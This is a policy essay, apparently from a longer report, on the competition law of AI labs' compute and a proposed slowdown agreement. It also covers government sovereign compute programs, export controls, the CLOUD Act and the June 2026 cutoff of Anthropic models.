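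Groq designs chips for running finished models. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia had taken a nonexclusive license to its technology and that its founder, president and other employees would join Nvidia. Groq kept its name and its cloud business. Microsoft's deal with Inflection also combined a license with the hiring of a team, and Britain's CMA treated that deal as a merger. In principle, the CMA could have reviewed the Groq deal on the same grounds.

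A US challenge would have been harder because Groq's market share was almost certainly below the 0.83 percent threshold for presuming harm under the guidelines. The government would have had to prove that Groq was likely to become a serious competitor.

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. US law doesn't require an antitrust filing when the same person already controls both companies, which for corporations generally means holding at least half the votes. Elon Musk ran both. Regulators would have had difficulty supporting an objection even after a full review, because a rocket company and an AI lab hardly compete. The merger gave xAI, the owner of Colossus 2, more money, which antitrust law doesn't forbid.

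### Could rivals demand access to a cluster?

In 1912 the US Supreme Court ordered the railroads that controlled the bridges and terminals at St. Louis to admit competing railroads on fair terms. Lower courts later developed this into the "essential facilities" doctrine. A federal appeals court set out four conditions in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), and a lab that wanted to force its way into Colossus 2 would have to meet them all:

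- **A monopolist controls the facility.** Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s. That is only about 7 percent of the 20 million or so in the world at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of today's total.
- **A competitor can't reasonably duplicate it.** Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft all own sites at least half as large. A small lab couldn't afford one, but courts usually ask whether anyone could build a substitute, not whether this plaintiff could.
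- **The owner refuses access.** SpaceXAI already rents part of the site to Anthropic, a direct competitor.
- **Sharing is feasible.** A bridge can often carry another railroad's trains without stopping its owner's. Chips that train one company's model aren't available for another's, so an order to share would take computing power away from the owner.

The claim therefore fails on the first two conditions and probably on all four. It would be stronger if a court defined the market as single sites big enough for the largest training runs, because there are few of those. But the largest sites are growing so fast that a site with no equal today may have several within a year.

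The Supreme Court has become skeptical of the essential facilities doctrine. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it noted that it had never recognized the doctrine and warned that judges are badly placed to set prices and terms for forced sharing. It left some room for cases like *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a company ended a profitable arrangement with a rival, apparently to hurt the rival. If SpaceXAI suddenly ended Anthropic's access to Colossus 2 at a loss to itself, Anthropic would have a more plausible case than a company that had never had access, though Anthropic's contract would probably protect it better than antitrust law.

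EU law is somewhat more generous to companies seeking access. A dominant company may have to share something that is indispensable to its competitors. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court relaxed the indispensability requirement for platforms that the owner had built for others to use. A cloud company's cluster might be such a platform, but its owner would still have to be dominant, and no operator of a single cluster is close to that.

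### The labs' agreement to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed agreement the same day. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026).

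On September 18 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under section 1 of the Sherman Act. They say the companies' slowdown agreement makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages and a court order. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

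Because the executives spoke openly, it is easy to prove what they said. It is harder to prove that they agreed on anything definite, since praising a competitor's essay does not commit a company to training smaller models. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better their chatbots would otherwise have been, and that difference is hard to value in dollars.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since made a more specific proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. They call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not propose a first limit, an inspector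 or a penalty.

They would measure capability by perplexity. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested this measure a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

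On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures on loss, the logarithm of perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but doubts that loss is enough. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which does much to make models useful. A limit on loss alone would therefore encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, and a lab could also game the measure.

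### Would it be lawful?

A court would first ask whether there was an agreement. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one in which labs "individually" adopt "common limits". If Anthropic decided to stop at a certain loss until it could monitor its models better, regardless of what OpenAI did, it would be acting alone. That would be lawful even if OpenAI chose the same threshold.

But OpenAI's leaders argue that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. A promise that a company would make only if its competitors did too looks much more like an agreement than one it would make alone. OpenAI's best evidence that it will act alone is its September pause in training and testing its most capable models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

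If the labs had an agreement, they would have to defend it as reasonable, and the precedents are bad for them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so a defendant can't argue that competition itself is dangerous. Amodei's argument for slowing down together is close to the one the engineers made.

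Antitrust authorities have also brought cases over agreements to hold back technology. The US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers in 1969 for agreeing not to compete on pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement among AI labs would differ because it would hold back a technology that might harm the public, rather than one that would protect it. That difference matters morally and might sway a judge, but it doesn't fit easily into a test about competition.

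The labs' better defense is that they would be setting a safety standard. Courts often allow industry standards under the rule of reason if the process is fair and buyers benefit. They would probably allow labs to adopt a common test of whether people can still monitor a model, and to share accident reports. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

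A binding ceiling on capability is different because it limits how good the product may be. It would probably be illegal in the United States without an exemption. In its defense, the labs could argue that competition from companies outside the agreement would protect customers, but the stronger that competition is, the less the agreement would slow AI development.

### What an exemption would have to cover

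ABC News reports that Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations would not cover a limit on capability agreed in them. Its protection would also depend on who granted it. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't plan to sue, but customers and state governments could still sue unless a statute prevented it.

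Congress could write a new antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill at one stage in 2026. To protect an agreement to limit AI capabilities, an exemption would have to name that kind of agreement explicitly. It should exclude agreements on prices, customers and wages, let new companies join on equal terms, and expire unless Congress renews it.

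Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the law on which Biden's reporting rules relied, already offers another route to antitrust protection. The president can approve voluntary agreements between companies if he finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defense, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive option would work. The government used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using it to slow an industry would be new, and opponents would surely challenge it.

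The Trump administration has shown little interest in granting AI companies an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes FTC chair Ferguson as saying that when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off". Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar response from the administration to what it calls a request for a broad exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

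Their suspicion is reasonable, because the leading labs would gain from a rule that froze the ranking while they were ahead, whether or not that was why they wanted it. An exemption could reduce this danger, for example by requiring the government to set the limits and attend the meetings. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety. He is right about shared tests, but agreeing to a shared limit without an exemption would be risky.

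Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, writes that the labs have nobody to ask for a waiver in the EU. EU law exempts agreements that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. Companies must judge for themselves whether they qualify and risk a fine if they are wrong. The last condition would be particularly hard to meet if all the leading labs adopted a ceiling.

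A limit set by law would avoid most of these problems. If the SAFE AI Act passed and the Commerce Department ordered every large developer to stop at a certain capability, the developers would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with one another. US courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The labs can therefore jointly ask Congress for a limit that they probably couldn't lawfully agree on themselves.

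## 2023 to 2026: sovereign compute and the case for and against it

The companies that might agree to limit AI are nearly all American, and so are the owners of the largest clusters. Since about 2023 many other governments have begun to pay for "sovereign compute", computing capacity that a state can rely on and govern. They use the term for at least four different things:

- **Location:** the chips are on national territory.
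- **Ownership:** the state or a national company owns them.
- **Operation:** people who answer only to national law run the machines, hold the data and decide who gets access.
- **Supply:** no foreign state can cut off new chips, spare parts or software.

A Microsoft data center in Sweden meets only the location test. Swedish inspectors can enter it, but an American company owns and runs the chips. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, meets the tests of location, ownership and operation, but fails the supply test because its chips come from Nvidia. Almost no country passes the supply test. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch lithography machines. China comes closest, but it has to accept fewer and slower chips.

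### Where the chips are and who runs them

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of the Oxford Internet Institute began with location, because a state can regulate machines on its own territory. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, they mapped which countries host AI chips in public clouds. They call countries with enough chips to develop models the "Compute North", countries whose chips mainly run finished models the "Compute South", and countries with no significant AI chips "Compute Deserts".

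*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), a second paper by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, also considers the nationality of a data center's owner and the origin of its chips. The researchers counted 225 cloud regions, each a group of connected data centers, on the customer websites of nine large cloud companies. Only 132 regions had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

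This method probably understates the concentration, because a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with 100,000. It also leaves out clusters that the nine companies don't rent out, such as Colossus 2 and most public supercomputers. Still, it shows that many countries that host AI chips have no company of their own running them, so location can be misleading.

Other researchers emphasize operational control. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty as the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them within local limits. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as a range, from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers. Every program described below falls between the two.

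### The EU's gigafactories

JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, is the EU's most powerful public machine for AI. It is still among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) estimates JUPITER's capacity at around 24,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 percent of Colossus 2's.

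The call, published in July 2026, invites companies to build seven much larger sites, which the EU calls AI gigafactories:

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum at first (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 each | 40,000 each |
| Minimum when complete | 75,000 each | 100,000 each |
| EU money at first | €100 million each | €200 million each |
| EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million each | Up to €800 million each |

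Participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution, which brings the public total to €10 billion. The Commission hopes private investors will add €20 billion. Most of this money is uncertain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion. The rest depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

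EuroHPC JU will buy computing time at an agreed price, for example over five years, and the winning companies will build and run the sites. Its payments can't exceed 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. A large site would therefore have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion from the EU.

An EU-controlled organization must lead each project, and qualified staff inside the EU must run the critical systems. The rules are looser for large "anchor" customers, so an American cloud company could run its own part of a gigafactory without meeting the sovereignty conditions. The site would still have to screen the people using it. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, had asked EuroHPC JU in March to exclude any consortium that a non-European cloud company dominates.

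The call is weakest on chip supply. Bidders should plan for European-controlled software within four years of opening, but EuroHPC JU only encourages them to consider European chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).

Bidding for the large sites closed on December 3, 2026. EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the medium sites to February 4, 2027, because some governments needed more time to approve their share of the funding. The winners will have up to 18 months after signing to start operating, so the first sites may not open until mid-2028. If the computing power of the world's largest site keeps doubling every seven months until then, a new gigafactory with 40,000 H100-equivalents will have less than half a percent as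 much.

### National programs

Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers and startups time on public machines, mainly Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. In June 2025 the government promised an extra £1 billion to expand the resource twenty-fold by 2030, to the equivalent of roughly 110,000 H100s.

France has relied mostly on private money. In February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in AI, much of it from foreign investors such as the UAE. Mistral, the leading French AI developer, announced a data center with 18,000 Nvidia GB300s that June. A large public supercomputer, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027.

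India subsidizes the rental of AI chips. In 2024 its government approved about $1.25 billion for the IndiaAI Mission. By late 2025 private companies were offering 38,000 chips through the program, and users paid less than a dollar an hour for each.

Canada has set aside C$2 billion for its sovereign compute strategy. One of the first awards, up to C$240 million, went to the Canadian AI developer Cohere, which planned to buy computing power from a new Ontario data center run by CoreWeave, an American company. The money supported a Canadian developer and the use of chips located in Canada, but not Canadian ownership or operation of those chips.

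Japan awarded Japanese cloud companies about ¥115 billion in subsidies in 2024, most of it to SoftBank and Sakura Internet. A Japanese public research institute also runs ABCI 3.0, a machine with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. South Korea spent about ₩1.46 trillion on some 13,000 chips in 2025, mostly Nvidia's B200, and let Korean cloud companies run them. It planned to raise the government's total to 50,000 chips. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have negotiated large purchases of Nvidia chips with Washington, but American companies are to operate most of those in the UAE.

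The table compares the programs, converting each B200 or GB300 into 2.5 H100s. Most of the figures from outside the EU date from 2025.

| Program | Public money | H100-equivalents running or bought | Location | Ownership | Operation | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (JUPITER, gigafactories) | €10 billion planned for gigafactories | 24,000 | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| UK | £1 billion for expansion | 5,400 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
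| France (Mistral, private campuses) | Mostly private money | 45,000 planned by Mistral | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | No |
| India | $1.25 billion | About 38,000 | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Canada | C$2 billion | Main public machine planned | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | No |
| Japan | ¥115 billion for cloud companies | 6,100 in ABCI 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea | ₩1.46 trillion | About 28,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but it makes most high-bandwidth memory |
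| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Through state-backed companies | UAE's first 200 MW in testing | Yes | Partly | Mostly American in the UAE | No |

If India's mix of chips averages one H100-equivalent per chip, the machines counted here total about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of Colossus 2. Google, the largest of the five American companies that together hold 71 percent of the world's AI compute, must have had at least 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 28 times the total for these programs.

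The plans are larger. Once completed, the gigafactories, Britain's expansion, South Korea's 50,000 chips and the first phase of the UAE campus would together come to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is still only three-quarters of what Colossus 2 had in late November 2026, and much of the planned capacity won't exist before 2028.

### What an Nvidia cluster still depends on

Most of these programs use Nvidia chips and so remain subject to US export law. Most buyers in Britain or France currently need no license, but the US government can change that quickly. The November 2026 rule took effect for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries three days after BIS released it.

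An existing cluster could keep running for some time after losing its supplier. Nvidia's drivers and CUDA would work without updates, but the operator would stop receiving security fixes, and newer AI software might eventually not run on the old versions. Broken chips would be a more immediate problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and faulty chips or their memory caused about 220 of them. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would develop a fault each year.

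Some faulty chips work again after a restart, so the share that needs replacing is lower than the share that fails. If a national cluster lost 5 to 9 percent of its chips a year and had no spares, it would have 75 to 86 percent of them after three years. A government that bought 10 percent more chips than it needed could delay the decline by one or two years.

The cluster's share of the world's AI compute would shrink much faster. If the world total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a cluster that can't expand will have one-eleventh of its original share after two years. An export ban would therefore do little immediate harm to a hospital that runs an AI model on a national cluster, but would badly hurt a company trying to train models that compete with the best.

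### The CLOUD Act

Europeans also worry about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that concerns data rather than chips. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. If investigators have a warrant or other legal order, the act requires a cloud company under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. The act doesn't give investigators the power to shut down a service.

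The CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data that Microsoft stores in Sweden, because Microsoft controls the data wherever it is located. National ownership and operation give much better protection, although a European company with a large American business might also fall under US jurisdiction. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval, though he said this had never happened.

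Encryption helps if only the customer holds the keys, because Microsoft could then hand over only unreadable files. It is harder to use for AI, because the chips have to decrypt data to calculate with it. Newer Nvidia chips can decrypt and process it in a protected area that the cloud company can't read. The customer then has to trust the security of Nvidia, which is also an American company, instead of the cloud company's.

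### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* on June 3, 2026. It would turn these concerns into rules for public bodies that buy cloud services. Each body would assess the risk of foreign control and choose a service at one of four levels. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* describes the requirements and gives the Commission's estimates for most of the shares below. ICLE reports the Commission's estimate that about 10 percent of uses would need the top two levels, and the level 3 share follows from that figure.

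| Level | Main requirement | Share of public uses | Open to American cloud companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and infrastructure in the EU | About 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Staff in the EU too; safeguards against foreign access and sanctions | About 20% | Yes, probably after some restructuring |
| 3 | Owned and controlled in the EU or a country the Commission recognizes | About 9% | Only through a suitable joint venture |
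| 4 | No foreign control of the company or its software | About 1% | No |

Level 1 is mostly about location, level 2 about operation, and level 3 adds ownership. None of them secures the supply of chips. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, object that the proposal checks software for foreign dependence but expressly leaves out hardware, although the two are closely connected.

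The distinction between software and hardware is awkward for Nvidia's drivers and CUDA. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains that a level 4 provider must prove that no foreign company controls the development of its software components. If Nvidia's software counts as a component, no cluster of Nvidia chips could reach level 4. If regulators treat it as part of the hardware, a service could reach level 4, the EU's highest sovereignty rating, while relying entirely on American chips.

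Industry groups criticize the proposal from the other side. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) presents the objections of a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. ICLE, an American research center on law and economics, argues that the most important cloud and AI services cannot realistically be fully insulated from other countries. It also fears that governments will push more uses into the upper levels than the Commission expects.

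Warso and Irion, by contrast, expect the act to largely preserve the status quo. The proposal reserves the higher levels for activities that help preserve public order, so a city might not be allowed to demand a fully European cloud for its schools. The Commission itself estimates that American companies would keep access to about 90 percent of public uses, which supports their view. The European Parliament and member governments still have to negotiate the text, and Mondaq expects no adoption before 2027.

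### Cutoffs that happened and cutoffs that people fear

On June 12, 2026, nine days after the Commission presented its proposal, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the best AI models. The requirement applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

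Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that applying export controls to AI models and to access to them is unprecedented. The department imposed the controls through a letter to a single company, and such a letter takes effect without a published rule. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

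In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. For an Indian company, European law can be as much of a risk as American law. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of EU sanctions, and restored them after Nayara went to court.

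In all of these cases an American company stopped providing a service that it ran itself. No one is publicly known to have remotely disabled a customer's Nvidia chips, and Nvidia denies that its chips have a kill switch. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the possibility in 2025 but published no evidence. Remote shutoff is still plausible in principle. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable the EUV machines it had sold to TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. A government worried about this can keep a cluster's control systems off the internet and test updates before installing them, but it can't easily inspect the design of the chips.

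A national cluster would not have restored access to Fable 5, because the model's weights belong to Anthropic and no European government could have run it without them. The cluster would have helped only if another good model had been available to run on it.

### The case for a national cluster

The June cutoff is the best evidence for the security argument. It lasted 18 days, came without warning and affected users in allied countries who had done nothing wrong. An agency running an open-weight model on a national cluster would have been unaffected. Skeptics can answer that the cutoff was short and that other American models stayed online, so using several suppliers would have been cheaper than building a data center. This answer is convincing for most businesses but less so for a military or a grid operator, because Washington could send the same letter to every American supplier.

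Public research is also a reason to build, even when governments are on good terms. University researchers can rarely pay commercial prices for thousands of chips, and companies have little reason to fund work that anyone can use. Britain could support such research by giving scientists vouchers for rented chips. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists vouchers as one form of public compute program, alongside publicly owned supercomputers and networks of smaller facilities. Vouchers are quicker to introduce and easier to cancel than a public machine, which makes more sense when demand is steady or when researchers work with data that can't leave the country.

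Supporters also expect sovereign compute to give governments bargaining power. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, argues that rules without any fallback capacity are easy to ignore when they matter most, and recommends a small amount of shared compute, enough to make dependence reversible. The argument is plausible for disputes with a cloud company. If Microsoft raised its prices or refused to follow a local law, a government with its own machines could move its most important work to them. The argument is much weaker for disputes with Washington, because the fallback runs on American chips and could not grow without them.

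The strongest argument for national operation is local law. A court can order a national operator to show how an AI system handled medical records, and no foreign investigator can demand the same records from that operator. But this benefit depends on who runs the chips and holds the data, so a government can get it from a modest cluster for sensitive work without matching the size of American sites.

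### Cost, aging chips and empty racks

National clusters are expensive, and they are good value only if they are well used. Colossus 2's estimated cost is about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, including its share of the site. At that price, an H100-equivalent in constant use for four years would cost 91 cents an hour before electricity and staff. If it were busy only 40 percent of the time, each useful hour would cost $2.28. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour, a government would have to keep its chips busy about 46 percent of the time to match the cost of renting, and more once it paid for power.

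Idle capacity is a known problem. In 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. Local governments and investors had built many centers without experienced operators or suitable customers, even though leading Chinese AI companies were short of chips.

The EU's plan to buy computing time instead of machines reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The companies building a gigafactory must find private customers for most of its capacity, so they have a reason not to build too much. Taxpayers would still lose money if public users didn't use the hours that EuroHPC JU had bought. American cloud companies are among the customers most able to fill such a site, which is why the EU accepts looser sovereignty rules for them.

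Chips also become outdated quickly. The GB200 performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as the H100, which came out two years earlier. A government that takes three years to plan and build a cluster may open it with chips that the market leaders are already replacing. This is a strong objection to a cluster meant to train the best models. It matters less for scientific research or public services, where a four-year-old chip can still run many useful models, although it uses more electricity than a newer one for the same work.

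Nvidia has promoted the idea of sovereign AI more than any other company. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a meeting of governments in Dubai in 2024 that every country should own the production of its own intelligence. In August 2025 the company expected more than $20 billion of revenue from sovereign AI that year, more than double the previous year's total. Huang's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to ask which kind of sovereignty he is selling. Nvidia can help a country meet the tests of location, ownership and operation, but a country that met the supply test would no longer need Nvidia.

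### Alternatives to a cluster of one's own

Allies can pool capacity, as EuroHPC JU already does. Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time at the gigafactories together, and a country that doesn't host a site can buy time elsewhere. Estonia could never justify 100,000 chips of its own, but it can use a share of a German or Spanish site. But Estonia would then depend on its partner in a crisis, and in March 2020 Germany and France restricted exports of medical masks, even to other EU members. A pool would need rules, agreed in advance, on who gets time when demand exceeds capacity.

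A government can also negotiate guaranteed access to foreign machines. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. Such promises help in a commercial dispute or against a hasty order. But a contract can't require a company to break its own country's law, and most contracts excuse a supplier whose government forbids delivery. A treaty would be stronger, although a government can withdraw from it.

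Some countries have leverage because they supply a part that nobody else can replace soon. SK Hynix and Samsung make 83 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so a long American cutoff of South Korea would also endanger Nvidia's production. The Netherlands has similar leverage through ASML's chipmaking machines. This leverage costs nothing extra once the industry exists, but few countries can build such an industry on purpose. Using it is also dangerous. ASML's machines contain American parts, for example, so the Netherlands and the United States could stop each other's production.

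Open-weight models are the cheapest protection against the kind of cutoff that happened in June 2026. Once a government has downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a standard server with eight H100s. A few hundred such servers could support many public services. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, is only about three months behind closed models by Raschka's estimate.

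But that model and most of its closest rivals are Chinese. Its developer could stop publishing new versions, and users may find it hard to detect hidden flaws or political bias in the weights. They could switch to the best American open model, but that would add a few more months' delay. Neither weakness of the Chinese model is as serious as losing a service overnight, because the old version keeps working while the government looks for another model.

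### Five countries under license

The November 2026 rule, which requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, is a practical test of these ideas. Hosting chips domestically let countries keep existing data centers running but did not help them secure new ones. It may even have hurt Malaysia, because its large data centers attracted the Chinese customers and smugglers that BIS was worried about.

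National ownership was a disadvantage under this US rule, which exempted qualifying American buyers from the country license but not local ones. A government that had subsidized local cloud companies would have been worse off under it than one that had invited American companies in. National ownership would instead be an advantage in a case about access to data, because the CLOUD Act reaches Amazon but might not reach a Singaporean competitor.

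National operators would have kept decisions about data and users with the local government, within limits. A Malaysian operator can refuse an American request for a customer's records if US law doesn't reach it. It can also keep renting a large cluster to a Chinese company if Malaysian law allows that, but doing so risks its future supply of American chips.

Only an independent supply would have protected all five countries from the license requirement, and none of them has one. Chinese chips are a difficult alternative. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system based on Huawei chips, days after the US government had warned that using such chips anywhere might violate its export rules. Her office withdrew the announcement within about a day. Huawei can't make enough chips even for China, and a country that relied on it would still depend on a foreign supplier.

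Malaysia has some leverage as a supplier, with about 13 percent of the world's chip packaging and testing. But much of that work is on ordinary chips, and other countries could take it over more easily than they could replace South Korea's memory chips. Contracts also gave buyers little protection, since Nvidia's halt in shipments to Southeast Asia delayed orders they had already placed.

Pooling would have worked only with partners outside the license requirement. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, neighbors that were natural candidates for a shared cluster, all came under the requirement on the same day. An agreement to use machines in Japan would have given them access to chips that the rule doesn't restrict by country. Brazil, whose national AI plan includes a public supercomputer, could look for a similar arrangement in Europe while it waits for its own chips.
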